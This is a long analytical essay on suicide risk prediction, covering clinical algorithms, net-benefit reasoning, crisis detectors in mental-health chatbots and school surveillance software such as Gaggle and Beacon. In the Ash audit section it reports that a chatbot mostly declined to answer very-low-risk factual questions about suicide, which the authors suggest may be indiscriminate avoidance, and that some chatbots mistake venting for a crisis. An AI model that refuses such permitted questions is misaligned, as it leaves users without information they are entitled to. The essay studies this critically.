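The low sensitivity is partly due to the choice of threshold. When a study reported several cut-offs, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the riskiest 5% of patients, because it is common in this field. If the outcome is rare, flagging 5% of people puts specificity at about 95% almost regardless of the algorithm. The finding that algorithms miss more than half of cases therefore depends on a convention that has no particular connection to the costs of missed cases and false alarms.

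### Why guidelines advise against risk scores

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells staff not to use risk tools or categories of low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. It wants staff to ask what each patient needs instead. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) explains that the tools predict poorly and that services may use a low score to withhold care. A patient turned away because of a low score may self-harm again.

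Little evidence supported this advice. The reviewers found no study that compared using a risk assessment with not using one. They included two studies that compared assessments by different professionals, such as nurses and psychiatrists, but acknowledged that neither met their criteria. The committee relied mostly on its members' experience. It also decided not to recommend further research, because new evidence "would be unlikely to affect practice".

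NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) extends the advice to all mental health practitioners in England and calls the continued use of static risk categories "unacceptable". Its main statistic is that staff had rated 80% of the mental health patients who died by suicide as low or no risk at their last contact. This figure alone can't show that the ratings were useless. If staff had rated only 2% of patients as higher risk, those patients, who accounted for the other 20% of deaths, would have died at ten times the average rate. If staff had rated 20% of patients as higher risk, the ratings would have contained no information.

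NHS England also says the practice persists partly because of a mistaken belief that it minimises liability. Justice Clark had a similar worry in *Tarasoff*, that therapists would act to protect themselves.

*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) reports that the 2016 Australian and New Zealand guideline agrees with NICE. The 2024 guideline of the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense supports screening with validated tools, but treats the effect of prediction models on suicide rates as an open question.

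### Net benefit

Once someone has chosen a threshold, net benefit can show whether using a model does more good than harm, which precision and sensitivity don't measure. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains net benefit using prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

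The calculation then has three steps:

1. Count the true positives, meaning the real cases that the model flags.
2. Count the false alarms and multiply them by the threshold odds, t / (1 − t). This converts them into the same unit as true positives, much as an importer converts euros into dollars before working out a profit.
3. Subtract the converted false alarms from the true positives and divide by the number of people.

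As a formula:

net benefit = (true positives − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / number of people.

Applied to 100,000 patients, the pooled figures for suicide give 700 cases, of which the algorithm flags 315 and misses 385. It also flags 4,965 of the 99,300 patients who are not cases. At a threshold of 1%, each false alarm counts as 1/99 of a true positive, so the false alarms cancel out about 50 true positives. The net benefit is therefore 0.00265 per person, equivalent to finding 265 cases with no false alarms.

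The model also has to do better than intervening for everyone and intervening for no one, since neither policy needs a model. The table gives net benefit per 100,000 patients.

| Threshold | Act on flagged patients | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 305 | 501 | 0 |
| 1% | 265 | −303 | 0 |
| 5% | 54 | −4,526 | 0 |
| 10% | −237 | −10,333 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.2%, the intervention is so mild, or a missed case so bad, that every patient should get it. At 10%, using the algorithm does more harm than treating no one. The algorithm is better than treating everyone or treating no one only when the threshold lies between 0.4%, the risk among patients it doesn't flag, and 6%, its precision, or the risk among patients it does flag. The same reasoning applies to any yes-or-no flag. Everyone should be treated if the average risk among unflagged patients is above the threshold,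 and no one should be if the average risk among flagged patients is below it.

A decision curve plots these net benefits across a range of thresholds. For a model that produces probabilities, the cut-off moves with the threshold, so each point on the curve has its own sensitivity and specificity. The pooled figures describe one fixed cut-off, which is why the algorithm in the table looks so bad at 10%. The threshold has to come from the harms of the two errors before anyone looks at the curve. Vickers and colleagues call using the curve to choose the threshold a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding".

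### A decision curve for a crisis helpline

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) presents decision curves for text much closer to what a chatbot receives. The study used 1,348 conversations between young people aged 14 to 25 and krisenchat, a German crisis text line. Three trained raters sorted the conversations into non-suicidal, suicidal ideation, and "advanced suicidal engagement", which covers thoughts about a method, intent, preparations and attempts. The researchers trained a language model on 1,011 of the conversations and tested it on the other 337.

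The model found all the non-suicidal conversations in the test and 72% of those with advanced engagement, with 69% precision for that group. For advanced engagement, Thomas and colleagues considered thresholds from 15% to 30% and found a net benefit of 0.20 to 0.25, better than acting on every conversation or on none. For ideation, they considered thresholds from 30% to 50% and found a net benefit of 0.10 to 0.18. For advanced engagement, an older type of classifier did worse than acting on every conversation, even though its overall ability to rank conversations was in the range researchers usually call acceptable.

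These results are probably too optimistic because the researchers duplicated conversations from the rarer categories until each category made up a third of the test set. If advanced engagement occurs in 5% of real conversations and the model's error rates stay the same, precision falls from 69% to about 19%. Net benefit falls to about 0.01 at a threshold of 15% and is negative at 30%. Thomas and colleagues also warn that the scores need recalibrating before use and that poor calibration may have inflated the net benefit.

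The thresholds are also questionable because the researchers based them partly on how common each category was in their sample, which has no bearing on how much harm each kind of error does. Using a 50% threshold means treating a failure to notice someone with suicidal thoughts as no worse than one needless intervention. That threshold might be defensible for calling an ambulance, but it seems far too high for asking a counsellor to read the conversation sooner.

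### How accurate is accurate enough?

*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulation of American adults who have a primary care doctor to estimate how accurate a prediction would have to be to justify the cost of acting on it. Every flagged patient gets a $76 evaluation and is offered one of two interventions. The cheaper one is a series of follow-up phone calls after the patient has made a safety plan, and the more expensive one is cognitive behavioural therapy. An intervention counts as worthwhile if it costs the health system no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, meaning a year of life in full health.

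| | Follow-up calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed, at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| Precision needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Precision needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

So the calls are worthwhile even if only about 1 in 125 flagged patients would attempt suicide that year. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors accept similar odds elsewhere. US guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes 0.6% to 2%.

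The published cost of $107,000 per quality-adjusted life-year is close to the recalculated figure. With a sensitivity of 25%, the calls add $167 and 0.0016 quality-adjusted life-years per person, or about $104,000 per quality-adjusted life-year. The published precision at a sensitivity of 17% is 0.8%, but the simulation's rate of 174 attempts per 100,000 people a year would give 0.6%. The published precision fits a base rate of about 0.23%, close to the average of the risks that Ross and colleagues entered into the model. The likely reason for the difference is that 174 is an average over the patients' remaining lives, and the rate falls as those at highest risk die. The gap is small compared with the other uncertainties, such as the 95% confidence interval for the 17% sensitivity, which runs from 7% to 37%.

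Three assumptions matter more:

- **The interventions work on these patients.** The trials mostly involved people who came to an emergency department, often after an attempt. If the interventions were half as effective for people whom an algorithm picks out, the precision needed for attempts would double, to 1.6% for calls and 3.4% for therapy.
- **A life-year is worth $150,000.** At $50,000, the calls would need a sensitivity of 57% instead of 17%.
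- **False alarms cost only money and time.** Ross and colleagues had no data on harms such as stigma in primary care, so they left them out. Suppose a flag upset each patient as much as losing one day of healthy life. At $150,000 a year that is about $410, more than twice what the health system spends on the evaluation and calls. The precision needed for attempts would rise from 0.8% to about 2.7%.

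How cost-effective the calls are also depends on whose costs count. At a sensitivity of 25%, the calls cost $107,000 per life-year when only health spending counts, but $57,000 when patients' time and lost productivity are included. The second figure is lower because a suicide attempt costs society much more than it costs the health system.

### Does low precision make prediction useless?

The algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reject would pass this test. At 95% specificity, their pooled sensitivity for self-harm is 46%, above the 17% needed for calls and the 36% needed for therapy. The comparison is rough because the populations differ, but the two groups of researchers disagree mainly about what would make the algorithms' accuracy useful, and little about how accurate they are.

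Spittal and colleagues object that a high cut-off directs expensive care mostly to people who don't need it, while most of those who will harm themselves get nothing extra. They would rather give everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm a proper assessment and effective aftercare. Their case is strong for these patients. About 16% return to hospital within a year after harming themselves again, and at the pooled error rates, patients the algorithm did not flag would still have a risk of about 10%. Any intervention worth giving at a 10% risk should therefore go to all patients seen after self-harm, and using a score to allocate it could only exclude some of them.

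The argument is weaker when helping everyone is impossible. No health system can phone every adult patient several times a year, so without a score, usually either nobody gets a call or doctors choose whom to call by instinct.

Spittal and colleagues also require very high precision. They consider predictions clinically useful only in hypothetical cases where precision is about 78% or more, and they exclude a case where it is 74%. Rejecting an intervention for a group in which 74% will harm themselves means treating a false alarm as almost three times as bad as a missed case. That weighting could be right for confining someone to a ward, but it is hard to justify for a phone call.

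In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) defend prediction, arguing that precision will always be low for an outcome as rare as suicide, and that this may not matter if being flagged does no harm and the intervention has other benefits. They want researchers to report probabilities instead of risk categories and to judge models by net benefit. They concede that nobody had yet tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes. By 2026 a randomised trial was under way in three large US health systems.

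Both sides have something at stake. Fazel helped develop several of the tools, as disclosed in the 2026 article. Greg Carter, a co-author of the pooled review, was the first author of the Australian and New Zealand guideline that the review supports.

Until trial results are available, the defenders seem right that low precision alone can't settle the question. The critics' worry about withheld care is still a good reason not to use scores to turn people away.

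### Predicting a death and recognising distress

Most of the pooled algorithms are designed to predict what a patient will do over the next months or years. The helpline model's task is easier because it only involves matching experts' ratings of a conversation that has already happened. The experts used the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard way to grade suicidal thoughts and behaviour that is itself poor at predicting deaths. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, a study of a shortened form in a psychiatric emergency department, reports a precision of at most 1.2% for later suicide at any cut-off.

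A chatbot that flags suicidal messages has a task closer to the helpline model's, so the pooled sensitivity of 45% is a poor guide to how many such messages it would miss. Suicidal impulses can shift within minutes, according to NHS England. Current messages may therefore contain warnings that old medical records don't, and a calm conversation yesterday is weak evidence that someone is safe today.

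Net benefit applies to chatbots unchanged, and their detectors also need to be tested at realistic base rates. The estimates of how well interventions work don't transfer to chatbots, because the 17% reduction in suicide attempts comes from trials of postcards, phone calls and home visits. A helpline number on a screen might do much less.

The right measure of precision depends on the intervention. The imaginary ChatGPT detector described earlier had a precision of 12.5% for signs of suicidal planning or intent. If suicide followed 1.2% of its true flags and none of its false ones, it would follow about one flag in 670. The real share is probably lower, because the 1.2% figure comes from psychiatric emergency patients, who are at unusually high risk. A company deciding whether to show a helpline number can reasonably focus on the one flag in eight that is correct, because a person with suicidal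 plans may welcome help whether or not they would have died. Sending the police to someone's home is much harder to justify unless it prevents a death or serious injury, and far fewer than one flag in eight may give them a chance to do so.

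## Crisis detectors built for mental-health chatbots

Some chatbots exist only to talk with people about their mental health. Several of their developers have published error rates for the software that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm, so outsiders have more data than they do for ChatGPT. The published data cover misses much better than false alarms.

### 20,000 conversations with Ash

Ash is a mental-health chatbot from the New York company Slingshot AI. Two parts of Ash can respond to a user at risk. The conversational model can detect the danger itself and give a crisis line number. In a separate safety classifier, a fast model flags anything in the user's messages that might be relevant, and a slower language model checks each flag. If the second model confirms the flag, a banner with crisis services appears, and Ash enters a "risk mitigation mode" that monitors its replies more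 closely for up to five turns.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited both parts on 20,000 real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data for research. The audit had three steps:

1. Another language model, the judge, read each conversation four times and looked for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
2. The researchers set aside the flagged conversations that the safety classifier had also caught.
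3. Psychologists read the rest. They decided whether the user was at risk and, if so, whether Ash had given crisis resources.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Readings that had to raise a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
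| Confirmed as risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, but the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had explained a private code in which colours stood for levels of suicidal thinking. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not trigger, but the conversational model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

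All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash talked the user out of an urge to self-harm, and the user left grateful feedback. The audit counts this third case as a failure because no crisis resources appeared, although the conversation may have helped more than a phone number would have. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, found the audit reassuring, but in *Chatbot Safety* he also points out that there is little evidence helpline pop-ups work.

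### What is the miss rate?

The January 2026 version of *Beyond Simulations* reports three failures as 0.015% of 20,000 conversations and as 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. A miss rate is usually the share of real cases that a system misses, and neither figure measures that. Adding another 20,000 conversations about work stress would halve the 0.015% without making Ash any safer. The 800 flagged conversations are a better denominator, but they include false alarms.

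The number of real cases is unknown because psychologists never read the 456 conversations that the classifier caught. But clinicians also read a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the software's decisions and found six cases, or 1%, which suggests about 200 cases in the 20,000 conversations.

| Denominator | Number | Three failures as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
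| Flagged by the judge | 800 | 0.38% |
| Estimated real cases | about 200 | about 1.5% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The third row covers what a user at risk would want to know, but it is also the least certain. All six people in the random sample received crisis resources, but six successes out of six are statistically compatible with a true miss rate as high as 46%. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failures affect at most about 0.5% of conversations. If only 1% of conversations are cases, that limit would still allow about half of the cases to be missed.

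The classifier alone did much worse than the whole system. Even if all 456 conversations it flagged were real cases, it missed 80 of 536, or 15%. If there were only 200 real cases, those 80 misses were 40% of them.

### The false alarms in the Ash audit

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI and a fifth has received research funding from it, which is a reason to look closely at what the audit left out. The psychologists read only conversations that the classifier had not flagged, so they could find cases where a banner was missing but not cases where one was unnecessary.

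If there were 200 real cases and the classifier missed 80, at most 120 of the 456 conversations it flagged were real cases, a precision of about 26%. This estimate is rough and rests on only six cases. At the top of the statistical range for the base rate, there would be about 430 real cases, and precision could be as high as 77%. Either way, some users probably saw the banner without being at risk.

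In the random sample, the judge flagged 11 conversations, and five of these were false alarms (a precision of 54.5%). Stamatis and colleagues say they deliberately favoured recall over precision, which suits software whose flags go to clinicians.

They also explain that they raised the judge's threshold from one flagged reading in four to three because the September setting had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reading. After the change, the share of reviewed conversations that psychologists confirmed rose from 16% to 51%. The evidence supports the decision, since none of the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice turned out to be a failure, and the true failure rate in that group is unlikely to exceed about one in 106. The change didn't affect users directly, because the psychologists were reading old conversations.

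Other evidence suggests that Ash is cautious with people who are not at risk. The researchers put 30 questions about suicide to Ash's conversational model without the classifier. Clinicians had rated four of the questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, as very low risk. Ash answered these directly about 5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 always did. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time and GPT-5 93%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that "indiscriminate avoidance" is one possible explanation.

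Researchers can count both false alarms and missed cases when people are already following the conversations. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* compares a detector with the moderators of a live peer-support service. The detector raised 12,602 flags that the moderators agreed with and 14,735 that they didn't, and it missed 1,799 cases. Its precision was 46% at a base rate of 8.5%. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 9% at the 1% base rate in the Ash sample.

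### Moving the threshold or improving the detector

Another experiment varied only the threshold. Five clinicians labelled 200 segments of real conversations from a mental-health chatbot. The researchers then gave one language model five prompts, each asking for more sensitivity than the last. The share of cases the model missed fell from 87% with the first prompt to zero with the last, while false alarms rose.

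A clinician choosing between two settings should ask how many extra false alarms the more sensitive one raises for each extra case it catches. The second most sensitive setting caught 98.9% of cases, which in a sample of this size probably means it missed one case in about 90. Suppose the most sensitive setting catches that case but also flags another 5% of the people who are fine. In 100,000 conversations, if 1% are real cases, it would catch 11 more cases and raise 4,950 more false alarms, or 450 for each extra case. That might be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot more careful. If a nurse phones everyone who is flagged, the clinician should probably choose the less sensitive setting.

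"Zero misses" also means zero misses as judged by the clinicians' consensus, and the model's errors were mostly on segments where the clinicians disagreed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate chatbot replies using the same instructions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about the most safety-critical items. Rating replies is a different task from spotting users at risk, but the result is a reason not to treat any small panel's labels as the truth.

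A better detector can reduce one error without increasing the other. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried to build one by repeatedly asking a language model to label a text safe, unsafe or in need of escalation. The software stops asking once one label is clearly ahead, so easy texts need fewer calls than ambiguous ones. If no label is clearly ahead after a fixed number of calls, the text goes to another agent, which is the same kind of model in a different role. If three agents fail to settle on a label, the text goes to a human.

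On 161 texts, the new detector lowered the false-alarm rate to 9.5%, from 15.9% with a single call, while the miss rate stayed at 28.3%. If that result holds, the new detector is better however one weighs false alarms against misses, leaving aside the cost of running it. The fall in false alarms therefore doesn't by itself show that the developer has started to worry more about them.

The improvement is less certain than 40% suggests:

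- The rates correspond to 7 false alarms among 44 safe texts and 4 among 42. The confidence intervals overlap heavily.
- Two more safe texts went to a human under the new method, and the false-alarm rate leaves such texts out. Up to two of the three avoided false alarms may therefore have become work for a clinician.
- Sending each text through the three agents just once, with no repeated calls, already cut the false alarms from 7 to 5. The adaptive method needed 80 to 90 calls per text.
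- On 250 Reddit posts, the false-alarm rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.7%, or from 47 posts to 45.

### From 87.5% precision to 6%

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter made by Verily, a health company that employs eight of the nine authors. The filter first checks whether a message shows a mental-health crisis, then labels the type, such as suicide, abuse or psychosis. The main test set has 1,800 messages written by language models, half of which show a crisis.

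For suicide, the filter's second stage had a sensitivity of 0.967, a specificity of 0.978 and a precision of 0.875. At a base rate of 0.15%, 100,000 messages would include 150 real cases. The filter would catch 145 of them and also flag about 2,200 of the other 99,850 messages, so its precision would be about 6%. Precision was higher in the test because about 14% of the messages in that part were about suicide, roughly 90 times the share assumed here.

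But 6% is too pessimistic in one respect, because Nelson and colleagues calculated those figures on the 898 messages that the first stage had already flagged as crises. The 17 false alarms there were mostly messages about some other crisis, which are easy to confuse with messages about suicide. On all 1,800 messages, specificity is 0.990 and the recomputed precision doubles to 12%.

It is too optimistic in another way, because the non-crisis messages in the test set are about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, which nobody is likely to mistake for suicide threats. On 794 human-written messages from a different dataset, specificity for any crisis fell to 0.859.

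| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision in the test | At a 0.15% base rate | At a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, messages already flagged as crises | 0.967 | 0.978 | 87.5% | 6% | 31% |
| Suicide, all 1,800 messages | 0.944 | 0.990 | 87.5% | 12% | 49% |
| Any crisis, messages written by people | 0.982 | 0.859 | 87.5% | 1% | 7% |

All three tests give the same precision, but at a 0.15% base rate the results differ by a factor of twelve. That rate is high for a filter that reads single messages, because it is OpenAI's figure for weekly users, and OpenAI's figure for messages is lower. The base rate for a mental-health chatbot might be closer to the one in the 1% column.

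Nelson and colleagues make a similar projection and conclude that people need to check the filter's alerts. Not every developer makes such a projection. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* presents a precision of 0.98 as a sign of few false alarms, but 104 of its 178 test messages were crises. If only 0.15% of messages were crises, the detector's precision would be about 4%.

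The Verily study also shows that the choice between two detectors can depend on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. On the 1,800 messages, the filter missed 9 crises and raised 7 false alarms, while OpenAI's moderation model missed 523 and raised one. If 0.15% of messages involved a crisis, the filter would raise about eight extra false alarms for each extra crisis it caught. The filter is therefore the better choice if a missed crisis is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely for a helpline message. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's model, which was not designed to detect some of the categories, such as neglect.

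### Does a false alarm cost only a second look?

Developers rarely publish a cost ratio, but they often say which errors worry them. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) prioritizes sensitivity because missed risk may be life-threatening. Karnam and Joshi add that false alarms tire clinicians, who may then respond less to real alarms. Nelson and colleagues also mention the burden on users who are not in crisis.

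Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, go furthest in the other direction. Their software is a language model that grades chatbot transcripts on the developer's own computer and flags possible crises. They argue that "over-triggering costs only a reviewer's second look", whereas a detector that flags too little leaves someone in danger unnoticed. In their test, the software caught 92% of crises and flagged 14% of messages when 12% were crises. (The labels came from three commercial models, whose scores they weighted using one psychologist's ratings.)

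These figures imply that it flags about 3% of harmless messages. At a base rate of 0.15%, a reviewer would read about 24 false alarms for every real crisis. At five minutes each, that is two hours of work, which is well worth spending to find someone in danger. The claim is therefore reasonable when a flag only sends a stored transcript to a reviewer, although the claim ignores the user's privacy. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a roughly similar system for the chatbot Sona, in which a classifier reads the transcript after each conversation ends and alerts a human clinician, who assesses the risk.

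The claim fails when the flag changes the conversation. In Ash, the banner appears and the monitoring mode starts before anyone has reviewed the conversation. The developers of another chatbot report in *Copewell* (2026) that the chatbot caught all 30 crises in a test but also tended to treat frustrated exaggeration as a crisis. In an example from Keeman and Keeman, a user was venting about being angry, and the chatbot told them to call emergency services if they might hurt themselves or others. No reviewer was involved, and the user bore the whole cost.

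*Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, cites a study in which safety guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. Someone who is upset but not suicidal loses a conversation that was helping. A suicidal user may lose one too, so even a correct flag can do harm.

Each action has its own threshold, so a setting that suits reviewers can be wrong for users. Suppose the benefit of catching a crisis is 100, the burden of a reviewer's second look is 0.1, and the harm to a user from an unwanted interruption is 2. The best threshold is then a crisis probability of about 0.1% for sending a transcript to a reviewer and about 2% for interrupting the user. If a developer tunes a detector for reviewers and then uses it to trigger a banner for users directly, the threshold is about twenty times too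 low, and counting reviewers' hours would not reveal the mistake.

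## School software that scans pupils' writing for self-harm

Many American school districts buy software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon are two widely used products. The two-party model of a company and its user has to include the district as a third party here, because the district is the vendor's customer and pupils can neither choose the product nor cancel it.

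### From a pupil's document to a phone call

Gaggle scans emails, documents, chats and calendar entries in Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and Canvas, a platform for coursework. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes what happens next:

1. Software looks for keywords and patterns that suggest self-harm, bullying, abuse or violence.
2. A Gaggle employee reads each flagged item in context and dismisses the harmless ones.
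3. A second employee judges how serious and urgent the rest are.
4. Gaggle emails the district's contacts about a concern that isn't urgent, and phones them if someone seems to be in immediate danger.
5. If three attempts to reach the school fail and a child's life seems to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child.

About 0.0036% of scanned items become incidents that Gaggle reports to a school, and about 0.41% of those incidents reach the police. Districts can also buy Gaggle After Hours, which notifies local authorities of imminent threats outside school hours and tells the district on the next business day. A message that would bring a counsellor during the school day could therefore bring a police officer at night.

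GoGuardian's Beacon covers web searches, browsing, email and AI chat sites. GoGuardian lets each district set a sensitivity level for each type of risk, so the district partly chooses its own threshold. The software sorts suicide and self-harm alerts into five groups, from "active planning", such as composing a suicide note, to research a pupil might do for a class. In the round-the-clock version, GoGuardian's staff check the active-planning alerts before phoning the school. WHYY reports that police in Baltimore responded to these alerts when school staff were unavailable.

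Under both procedures the school decides whether to call a parent, whereas some chatbot companies now alert parents directly.

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that six had human reviewers and two contacted the police. The count of six may be too low, since the paper lists Gaggle, which has human reviewers, as having none.

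### The alerts in Lawrence and Polk County

Vendors rarely disclose how many of their alerts are false, so the best figures come from public records and meetings. For an Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) obtained data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. If Gaggle followed its usual procedure, two of its employees had approved each alert before the district received it.

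These alerts also covered nudity, drugs and threats to others, so the false-alarm rate for self-harm alone could be quite different. The district can't easily tell whether it is. When a member of the public asked for any checks of the software's accuracy or bias, the district replied that it had no audits (published by Budington in *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*). Its only evidence that the software worked was a summary of how many alerts of each kind it had received.

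In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. About one alert in seven led to an involuntary hospitalisation case (72 in total) under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health examination of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Lawrence, a much smaller district, had more than twice as many alerts in under a year, so the Polk programme probably saw only the more serious ones.

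Lurye gives no results for the 72 examinations, so we can't tell how many involved a pupil who was dangerous or in danger. An examination shows only that someone thought a pupil might be. Some of the other pupils may also have needed help that didn't involve a hospital, so the remaining alarms weren't necessarily false.

### What happened to the pupils

The mildest false alarms do a pupil little harm. The Bend Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* describes a pupil whose search for "how to die" set off a Beacon alert and a phone call to a staff member. The pupil was looking for information and was in no danger. In Lawrence, Natasha Torkzaban said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

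Other pupils had a worse time:

- Security guards in Lawrence took a pupil named Morris out of class for questioning. According to the account in the AI Incident Database, Morris later worked out that the cause was a portrait of two girls in tank tops.
- In Marana, Arizona, a boy drafting an email to a teacher at home typed a joke about shooting up the school if he didn't get a better grade, then deleted it. The principal phoned his mother within an hour, and the school suspended him. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, reports that his family's lawsuit is before a state court. (The district uses Gaggle, Beacon's maker GoGuardian and a third product, Securly.)
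- In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her tan wrote that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software picked it up and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

None of these three cases is about self-harm. Families sue over arrests and suspensions, but few would want to publicise a child's psychiatric examination, so the public probably hears least about the worst false alarms over suicide. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic rather than helpful.

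Scanning can also harm pupils who never set off an alert. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021) warns that they may avoid searching for help on school devices. The Budget (2024), a student newspaper in Lawrence, reports that its adviser, Barbara Tholen, said pupils had come to see administrators as spies. If pupils stop confiding in teachers, the school may lose a better way than the software to learn who is at risk.

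### How many lives has the software saved?

Districts describe pupils they believe they reached just in time. In Seguin, Texas, an alert led a crisis team to a pupil with suicidal thoughts, and the superintendent told The Texas Tribune that this would not have been possible without Gaggle. In a statement to the US Senate, Gaggle (2021) quotes an official in Grand Rapids, Michigan, who recalled phoning a family at one in the morning and was "confident we saved that kid's life". Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

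There is no good reason to doubt that staff found pupils in distress, but it is much harder to know how many would have died. Most people who think about suicide, or even plan it, don't die by suicide, and a parent or friend might have noticed some of these pupils anyway. If 1% of 1,000 flagged pupils would have died without help, and all 1,000 survive, the alerts saved at most ten lives, even though staff would have 1,000 sincere accounts of pupils in distress who survived.

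The vendors do not account for this problem in their totals. Gaggle says its alerts helped save 1,408 pupils who were planning or attempting suicide in the 2020–21 school year. GoGuardian (2025) says Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm", which it defines in a footnote as the number of at-risk students it alerted schools about. GoGuardian therefore counts every such alert as correct and every response as successful.

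Gaggle also cites a survey in which educators credited their monitoring software with preventing a median of one suicide for every 200 pupils over two years. That equals 250 suicides prevented per 100,000 pupils a year. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 was about 11 per 100,000 in 2021, so the claim can be right only if these schools would have had more than 20 times that rate without the software.

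*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares 65 counties that used Beacon with 1,236 control counties. Youth suicide rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate in the Beacon counties was 26.4% lower. According to the abstract, causal inferences are limited. Districts that buy monitoring may also hire counsellors, and the pandemic affected some counties more than others. GoGuardian writes "we analyzed" when describing the study, which suggests the study wasn't independent of the company.

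The effect is also suspiciously large. If half of a county's young people had monitored accounts, their suicide rate would have to fall by about 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. Ross and colleagues assumed the same percentage reduction in suicide attempts for patients offered cognitive behavioural therapy, but here it would have to apply across all monitored pupils, including those Beacon never flagged.

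GoGuardian's other example is Neosho, Missouri. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that the district averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon and then had none for four years. If the earlier rate was stable, such a drop is unlikely to be chance. But districts tend to buy this software after an unusually bad period, Neosho also started other programmes, and companies advertise their best cases.

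A state could get stronger evidence by randomly choosing which schools start monitoring this year and which start later. Suicides are so rare that the trial would need about 2 million pupil-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter fall, even at the rate for ages 10 to 24. Hospital treatment for self-harm is far more common and would be a more practical outcome to measure.

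### Who pays for which mistake

If the software misses a pupil who then dies, the vendor could lose a customer and get bad publicity, whereas most of the harm from a false alarm falls on a pupil, who isn't its customer. False alarms can even help the vendor's marketing if its advertisements count alerts as children saved. The vendor does have some reason to limit them, because it pays for human reviewers and customers complain when alerts pile up. The Lawrence school district received nearly 190 alerts in the first few weeks, and the superintendent admitted that staff were overwhelmed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World.

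A district fears blame for a death it might have prevented, and the subscription is cheap by comparison. *Lawrence school board approves renewal of Gaggle software* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2024) reports that the board voted six to one in July 2024 to renew Gaggle for $53,411 a year. At the alert rate Lurye found, that is about $37 per alert, or $110 per alert that officials took seriously, not counting staff time.

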